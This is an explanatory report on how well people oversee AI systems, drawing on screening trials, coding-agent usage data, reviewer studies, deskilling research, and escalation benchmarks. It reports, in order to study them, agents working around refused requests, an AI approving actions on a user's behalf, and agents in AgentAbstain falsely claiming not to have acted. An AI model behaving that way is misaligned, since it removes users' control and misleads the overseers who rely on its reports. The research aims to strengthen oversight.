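The largest trial in this field had a much better result, and it used AI partly to divide the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

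| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Sánchez reports that the share of cancers found was 76.4% to 84.2% with AI and 68.9% to 78.3% without it (95% intervals), and that radiologists with AI had 44% fewer mammograms to read. False alarms did not rise, so the radiologists had not simply become more willing to call women back.

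The gain for patients is less certain than the gain in detection. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number that appeared between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found later or, in some cases, never. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the detected cancers would never have caused harm.

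The trial also did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. It compared two ways of organising a screening service, with no planted errors. Two small experiments suggest that radiologists defer to the AI when it is wrong. In one that Sánchez reviews, ten British readers found 71% of certain cancers on their own but 39% when they worked with an AI that had missed them. In the other, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

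These findings are compatible with the Swedish result. Skitka's students also did better overall with an aid, even though they missed what it missed. In Sweden, the AI's help evidently outweighed any harm from its mistakes, but the balance could be quite different if the AI made errors in 30% of cases, as in the second experiment.

### Does better AI make people careless?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether a better AI could make the combined work of a person and an AI worse. This might happen because people gain less by checking an AI that is right more often, so they check less.

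Some made-up numbers show how. If the AI is right in a share q of cases and the person corrects a share c of its errors without spoiling any right answers, then:

accuracy of the pair = q + (1 − q) × c

If an AI is right 75% of the time and a person corrects half of its errors, together they are right 87.5% of the time. If a new version is right 85% of the time, but the person relaxes and corrects only a tenth of its errors, their combined accuracy falls to 86.5%. Further improvement in the AI eventually makes up for this loss, and once it is right 95% of the time, the results are better than in both earlier cases even if the person never checks.

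Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and randomly assigned them AI recommendations of different quality. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, and the data included the applicants' real test scores. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort. The HBS AI Institute reports that those with the lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically choose the candidate it recommended.

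*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) examines a popular account of this experiment that makes a stronger claim. In that account, from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This should not be treated as a general rule. Recruiters can sensibly put in less effort when the AI is better than they are, and only the accuracy of their final choices shows whether they cut back too far. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a company that upgrades its agent cannot assume its staff will keep catching the same share of errors.

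### Where the pair gains and where it loses

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when the person alone was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone was better. One possible reason is that people who are better at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

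Those experiments used systems that are now several generations old, but a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies is consistent with their results. It found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics.

A well-known trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who used GPT-4 with doctors who did not. Sánchez reports that the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The adjusted difference between the two groups was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so a small benefit remains possible. In a later trial, 92 doctors worked through five cases that required decisions about tests and treatment. Those who used GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone, according to NEJM Clinician.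 They also spent longer on the cases, according to Mitchell (2025), in *Better Together*.

Relative strength is only part of the explanation, and Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking the AI's advice also matters. A radiologist can look at the spot an AI marks on a mammogram, but checking a diagnosis that a chatbot proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. No trial has tested this explanation directly, though *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

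Easy checking is not enough, however. The Greek teachers had the answer in front of them and still left much of the error in place, and the Danish doctors gave too little weight to a simple result with a stated accuracy. People also need a reason to overrule the system or accept its advice, and evidence that the AI has not already filtered may provide one. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors could question and examine the patient themselves. An analysis of their notes found no sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments, though this does not prove that they would have caught a mistake.

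How an organisation divides work between people and AI may matter more than how it words the AI's advice. The Swedish programme used AI to decide which cases warranted a second radiologist, an approach that did not depend on anyone overruling the AI case by case. By the same reasoning, if a coding agent points to a suspicious line, a programmer can test it in a minute, and the two together have a good chance of outperforming either alone. If the agent instead submits a complete redesign of the payment system, checking it properly could take nearly as long as doing the work, and the programmer who approves it may add little.

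## What usage records and interviews show about oversight at work

Anthropic published figures in August 2026 on how people use Claude Code in their own work, along with its experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone isn't enough to show that, because most of the commands are probably safe. The contrast with plans is more informative, but the two decisions differ in ways unrelated to care. A plan can be unsuitable without being dangerous, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. A programmer has little reason to object to a prompt to run the online shop's tests. So the gap doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, but they clearly don't accept everything the agent proposes.

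*SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real sessions with coding agents. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. They pushed back on its response about 46% of the time, even when they left all the code writing to the agent. People seem to supervise mainly by reacting to a plan or a result, and much less by stopping individual steps.

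### Prompts that never appear

The 97% covers only the prompts that users see. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. About 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any command that runs a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so the second kind of rule gives the agent nearly as much freedom as the first.

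These settings can reduce the share of dangerous commands that people stop. The paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands when a prompt appeared. If users at work did equally well, but a quarter of their sessions had no prompts and dangerous commands were just as common in those sessions, they would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall. The broad rules would lower that figure further.

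People switch prompts off partly because the alternatives take work. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic describes a sandbox as safe but hard to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. Turning off every prompt takes one setting. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

Logs can also overstate how many decisions people make. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. When users of Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, had chosen "Needs approval", an AI model sometimes approved actions for them. In one case, Claude created an email draft without asking the user. Counting every permitted action as a human approval would wrongly include that draft.

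### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval with the harm under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

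Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares will be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. The system could plausibly flag the modes at different rates, because a dangerous command may trigger a flag even when the classifier blocks it. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the reported one.

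Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Someone working on a live database might keep manual approval on because the work is risky, and that would make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic also does not report checking the AI model's grades against human judgement.

The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that manual approval lets serious harm through than that auto mode lets less through. Some of the harmful actions may have run under a user's standing rule, without the user approving each one, but manual approval was switched on and did not prevent them.

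### Do experienced users supervise better?

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

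Anthropic thinks users interrupt agents more often as they gain experience because they change how they supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interruption rates don't show whether the later approach is better supervision, because they don't measure how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

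Interruptions could rise even if people didn't watch the agent more closely. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it. Without approval prompts, the same person has to interrupt the agent, so some refusals would become interruptions.

The interruption rate also depends on how much the agent does in each turn. Suppose a beginner interrupts 5% of turns and each turn contains 10 actions, which is one interruption per 200 actions. If an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns and each contains 20 actions, that is one interruption per 222 actions. The experienced user's rate per turn is nearly double the beginner's, but their rate per action is slightly lower.

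Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways, since people who dislike an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions with it. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier reprint, 2026) that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the settings to suit a preference they already had.

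Developers' accounts suggest that most interruptions keep the agent on task rather than prevent damage. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

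The survey also partly tests Anthropic's interpretation that people who give agents more freedom compensate by supervising differently. Such people might review the remaining prompts more closely or use more safeguards. But in 48 of 77 comparisons between types of work and types of action, Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. None of 110 comparisons linked autonomy to the use of safeguards. These developers may still watch the agent's output more closely, which would support Anthropic's interpretation, but the survey did not establish whether they do.

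### Four hundred code reviewers over seven months

Usage records rarely follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows reviewers of finished code, using public records of pull requests that AI agents submitted to GitHub projects in 2025. It covers the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and who together wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

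The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. For some measures, they divided them into tenths instead.

| Measure | Early | Late | Reviews compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second halves |
| Typical wait before a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second halves |
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
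| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |

About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. They suggest that the longer waits reflect pull requests sitting in a queue rather than slower reading, although they could not measure reading time.

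They also checked whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone. In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved agents' code less often than people's code (30.7% of reviews compared with 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. General leniency would have raised both rates, so the change must have been specific to agents.

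Better code could explain why approvals rose for agents' code without a similar rise for people's. All four of the main agents in the data received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality over time, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. The typical pull request did not get smaller, but a change of the same size can contain fewer mistakes.

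They argue that well-founded trust would leave the number of comments unchanged. But a reviewer who reads just as carefully and finds fewer faults will write fewer comments, so the number of comments doesn't measure effort alone.

The approval rate has a similar weakness, because it counts reviews rather than pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, one review in three is an approval. If the next pull request needs only one round of comments before approval, the rate is one in two. The approval rate rises and comments fall, even though the reviewer approved both pull requests and applied the same standard.

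Yu and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate the effects of a reviewer's experience and the passage of time, and found that experience mattered more. But the two are hard to distinguish because each person's experience grows over time and the typical reviewer wrote only 17 reviews. Experience could also improve the code itself, since a reviewer who also assigns the agent's work may learn which tasks suit it and how to describe them.

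The records are a good reason to check whether long-serving reviewers still catch defects, but they don't show that reviewers have stopped. Defects found later in the approved code would be much stronger evidence. Early scrutiny may not have been good either, since people in the experiment on silent defects missed most of them even though they hadn't spent months reviewing agents' code.

### Why developers check plans and results

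Interviews help explain why people object to plans and results so much more often than they interrupt. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work, and identified four forms of oversight:

- A priori control means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it may never delete.
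- Co-planning means agreeing on an approach with the agent and breaking the task into small pieces.
- Real-time monitoring means following the agent's log as it works and stepping in when needed.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the result.

The developers said a lot about planning and reviewing, but they rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the planning made monitoring seem unnecessary, because agents finished small tasks quickly and developers could check each result. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer couldn't get the agent back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

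Developers put effort into planning so that they would have less to review later. Several then treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said they looked only at the plan and the end result: "I don't care what it does in between." This helps explain the high rejection rate for plans, but that rate is a limited measure of oversight, because a developer can reject three bad plans, approve a good one and still not notice when the agent departs from it.

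Developers used other shortcuts when they reviewed results. They treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, or skimmed the files and the agent's summary for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to them. This developer may have spent as much time on the review as a careful expert would, but had much less chance of finding an error.

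Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, and each correction can change several files, so developers have to review everything again. This explanation is fair, but the shortcuts can still miss defects like the ignored refund in the billing task.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now often run for much longer, so people may have more reason to monitor them and more to read if they do.

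### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about approval prompts. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

Of those 107, only 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

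When asked about permissions in general, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention, many more than said they read prompts carefully. Such self-reports are useful for finding out why people skip checks, but not for measuring how well they check.

People sometimes paid less attention because of their circumstances rather than habit. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would read nothing and test the result afterwards. Salerno and colleagues warn that software that learns from past approvals could treat the effects of fatigue or a deadline as a lasting preference.

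About 77% of practitioners said they paid more attention to requests to write or delete something or to give the agent extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. For read-only access, 98.1% said they were more willing to approve. That makes sense for ordinary project files, but read-only access can also expose passwords, a danger that players of the browser game often missed.

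Refusing an agent's request may not stop it from getting the same result another way. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, but a log would record each refusal as a successful intervention even if the agent later reached the same outcome by other means.

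In the survey by Wu and colleagues, how carefully developers reviewed an agent's code was a poor guide to how carefully they reviewed its actions before approving them. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

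The 61% may overstate the problem, because it counts anyone who often approved even one type of action without a close look. For individual types, the share across all developers ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can also be reasonable. But one in five developers often let an agent read secrets without a close look, and only 20% kept or audited a record of agents' actions, so many would struggle to find out afterwards what the agent had read.

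Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not know of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how carefully they approve actions. This does not show that warnings cause carelessness, because the survey took place at one time and some people may have learned about the risks from their own mistakes.

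The studies disagree about how much people adjust their supervision to the stakes. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, one developer approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. But Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2%. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

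These findings can be partly compatible. Cautious and relaxed people may both take more care with important work, but a relaxed person at their most careful may still check less than a cautious person does on an ordinary day. If so, a company that relies on each programmer's sense of risk will get very uneven supervision. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams instead agree on which actions need approval.

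Developers also find supervision tiring. In the same survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The respondents chose to take part and described their own behavior, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general finding that people who say they supervise carefully often leave large gaps in their oversight.

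### Knowing what to check in a biology laboratory

Unlike surveys, fieldwork can reveal how much a useful check depends on knowing the subject. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing whether agents could analyse videos of fruit flies. For one task, the agent had to label each moment of a leg's movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air).

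The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked for problems by plotting the positions of the fly's left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong before the agent had labelled anything. Ryo could see this at a glance without reading the agent's log.

The same plot could look perfect even if every label was wrong. To produce the labels, the agent has to turn positions into speeds, smooth them and apply a cut-off. It must also match the results to a separate file that records when the fly is walking, because the labels are meaningless while the fly is grooming or standing still. Python counts list items from 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, counts from 1. If the agent moves data between them and doesn't correct for this, every label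 can shift by one video frame, yet the program still runs without errors and the plot still shows the legs alternating.

To catch both faults, a reviewer needs to know how flies walk and how counting works in the two languages. Passi and Singh recommend that builders show overseers a few cues that matter for the task instead of exhaustive logs. The example supports this recommendation, but it also shows that one good cue can reassure people even when there are errors it cannot reveal.

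The team also debated how much of the scientific method to give the agent in advance. A short request left the agent to choose its own method, which exposed its mistaken assumptions. A long one supplied intermediate steps, file formats and helper programs. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short request, but the long one cost more to run. A long request is also less useful to a scientist who just wants an analysis, because spelling out every step requires much of the thinking they hoped to delegate.

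The laboratory team was unusually well placed to catch mistakes because its job was to evaluate agents, which gave it the time and motivation to compare their outputs with their logs. A scientist with a paper to finish has less of both and may accept a plausible plot without checking further.

### Losing the skill that supervision needs

Ryo could devise his check because he knew the work well. People usually gain and keep that knowledge by practising, and agents take over much of the practice. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial control rooms in 1983, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies it to AI. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may gradually become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

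The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

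Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), according to Sánchez. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop.

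Something other than the AI might explain the drop, because nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random. Sánchez points to seasonal differences, wider trends and changes in the mix of patients. The patient mix is a particular concern, because once a centre has an AI system, the patients doctors examine without it may differ from those they examined before. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

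Even if the AI caused the drop, three months of data cannot show whether the doctors had lost a skill or changed a habit. A doctor used to a system that points out growths might search less actively when it is off. A reminder might fix that quickly, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not whether they noticed growths that the AI had missed. Both tasks probably require the same ability to search an image, so the result is still a reason for concern about oversight.

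Other research on colonoscopy suggests that AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors working independently after training and found that those who had trained with AI performed better. Six people are too few to settle the question, and the result for beginners may not apply to experts, who may come to depend on the aid. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, described evidence in either direction as still scarce.

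Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the much broader claim that reliable oversight requires mental abilities that extended use of AI weakens, and that current agents make the problem worse because their design does not support those abilities. If they are right, adding a person to check the agent would be only a temporary safeguard, because the checking would gradually make that person worse at it. They want developers to treat overseers' needs as equal in importance to the agent's capabilities, with tools that support critical judgement and working rules that counteract the loss of skill.

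The position paper by Salerno and colleagues offers little evidence that its central claim holds for programmers. It cites a study in which students with coding agents did better at first on a task but understood the code less well. That is a problem for oversight, but it is not the same as losing the ability to program. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent "quite a bit of time" on a tiny change, such as a font size, because they had not written the code. That developer may have been as skilled as ever but unfamiliar with the program.

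The difference affects what an employer should do. Unfamiliarity with a particular program can begin with the first task someone delegates, and a better explanation of the changes might reduce it. A loss of general skill would develop more slowly, and people would need regular work without the agent to prevent it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, although the survey did not test whether this made them better at finding an agent's mistakes.

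## Tests of handoffs between agent and person

A programmer who is out of practice, or who has never read the agent's code, may still have to step in when the agent gets stuck. Their success depends partly on the handoff. Testers need different measures for takeovers, escalations and stops.

| Handoff | Who starts it | Example | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The person, or a system at its limit | A programmer finishes the voucher fix by hand | Time to regain good control, and the quality of the work afterwards |
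| Escalation | The agent | The agent asks which voucher the shop applies first | Questions it failed to ask, and questions it did not need to ask |
| Stop | The person | A programmer halts a command that is deleting files | Time until the last effect, and the state left behind |

A stop counts as a handoff because the unfinished work passes to the person, even if nobody continues it.

### How driving researchers test takeovers

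Researchers have long studied, usually in a simulator, how people take over when a self-driving car reaches a situation it can't handle. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment. The car drives while the participant does a memory task. After a random interval of 30 to 60 seconds, the car requests a takeover because it is seven seconds from a collision. The participant must drop the memory task at once and start driving. The researchers vary the difficulty of the memory task and the amount of traffic, from an empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometre.

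The memory task stands in for whatever people do while a machine works for them, and the random timing keeps participants from preparing. The seven seconds are the time budget, which is how long the person has after the request before the car can no longer drive itself.

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions of takeover time. Some researchers measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Time to physical readiness hardly changes with the situation, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex, so it is a poor indicator of whether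 the driver has understood what is happening on the road.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 520 cases. Liang and colleagues report that the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles showed a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, possibly because those drivers were already watching the road. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so designing for the average driver leaves many people too little time.

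Heavy traffic can delay a takeover more than distraction does. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds to either figure.

A fast response can also be a bad one. In another experiment, drivers responded in 2.10 seconds when they had a time budget of five seconds and in 2.89 seconds when they had seven. The review links tight budgets to overreaction and worse driving. After the first deliberate input, the driver still has to steady the car and avoid the obstacle. Liang and colleagues calculate from the budgets recommended in earlier studies that drivers need an average of 6.00 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so response time is less than a third of the time a safe takeover requires.

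Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it, so more time is not always better. Researchers have also not agreed on how to score the result. The review lists 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, a driver who brakes hard keeps a good distance from the obstacle, but the braking may be abrupt and uncomfortable.

Testers can use the same design for agents, but not the same numbers. For example, a programmer might answer emails while an agent fixes the voucher bug, until the agent fails at a random point and asks for help. The programmer might type a first command after 30 seconds, find the cause after six minutes and get the shop charging correct totals again after 25 minutes. A company that recorded only the time to the first command would badly underestimate how long the takeover took.

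People returning to a task also have to find out what happened while they were away. Most participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and do something else. But one said that after missing a point in the agent's work, "it's hard for me to go back".

The driving experiments measure how people respond to a request, so they leave out the common case in which an agent misunderstands its task and requests nothing. A test should therefore include some failures with no alarm, and measure response time from when the first evidence of trouble appears on the screen.

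### Freezing the task to test what people know

To measure whether people understood what was going on, which response times do not show, testers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The engineer Mica Endsley developed it for pilots in the 1980s. Testers freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays, ask questions about the situation and compare the answers with the simulator's record.

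The questions cover three levels of awareness: what is present, what it means and what will happen next. For someone supervising the voucher fix, they might be:

- Which files has the agent changed?
- Why did the last test fail?
- What will the agent do next if nobody steps in?

Unlike interviews held afterwards, the method does not rely on people's memories. It also separates two reasons for a bad takeover. A programmer who cannot name the changed files may need a better display, while one who answers every question correctly and still makes the wrong fix may need more skill or more time.

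Freezing interrupts the work, so testers should time takeovers in separate runs. Participants also learn from the questions what to watch for. Someone who has just been asked to name the changed files will probably look at them more carefully in the next run. Testers can reduce this effect by freezing only a few times per participant and varying the questions.

### Does the agent ask when it should?

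An agent misses an escalation when it proceeds without information or permission that only a person can give, and escalates needlessly when it asks about something it could have settled itself. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, 20 of which require a question. If it asks in 15 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80, it has missed 25% of the necessary escalations and escalated needlessly in 10% of the remaining tasks. Testers need both rates, just as they need both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for overseers.

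Users seem to complain more about missed escalations than about unnecessary ones. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of agent failures and counts 276 in which the agent took a consequential step without asking and 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. These counts don't measure how often each failure happens, because people are more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question.

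In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured escalation with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each task. For example, one database question referred to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague gave the missing fact only if the question targeted it and otherwise answered "irrelevant question".

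Most of the gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had tools for exploring the database, but only 11% without them. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many of the important ones.

The benchmark's Ask-F1 score combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap.

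Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%, so agents can't do well by asking about everything.

The models of spring 2026 did poorly when information was missing. Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for the missing ones. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%.

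Newer models do much better. These are some of the scores on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026. They appear to show the share of tasks solved when the agent had to ask.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
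| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

Each score has a margin of error of about four to six points, so the top three are effectively tied. The leaderboard's commentary still lists a 24% success rate for Opus 4.6, so the list can't safely be compared with older figures. Within the list, however, the improvement is large. Since no agent can reliably solve these tasks without asking questions, the best models must now be asking many of the right ones.

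A high score does not show that an agent asks questions at the right times in ordinary work. Every task in the benchmark is missing information, and the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available. An agent that has learned to expect missing information would score well but might ask people unnecessary questions when their requests are complete.

The instructions and the surrounding software also affect the result. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) added strong instructions to ask and a new tool for asking. The success rate of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code with Opus 4.7 rose only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code tended to infer answers from the existing code, and it improved more when the researchers forbade that. A company should test an agent with the settings its staff will use, because a score from another setup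 may be far off.

### Tasks with nothing missing

To measure needless escalations, testers need complete tasks as well as incomplete ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for *AgentAbstain*. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

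Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini scored 90.5% when it should act and 65.4% when it should hold back, while Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0%. A company worried about deleted databases would prefer Opus's profile. All 17 models predate today's leading models.

Some failures would mislead an overseer. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed it had not. In another 17.8%, it did not act but never clearly refused or asked, so the user would not have known that they needed to respond. Testers should check both what the agent did and what it told the person, because one can be wrong even when the other is right.

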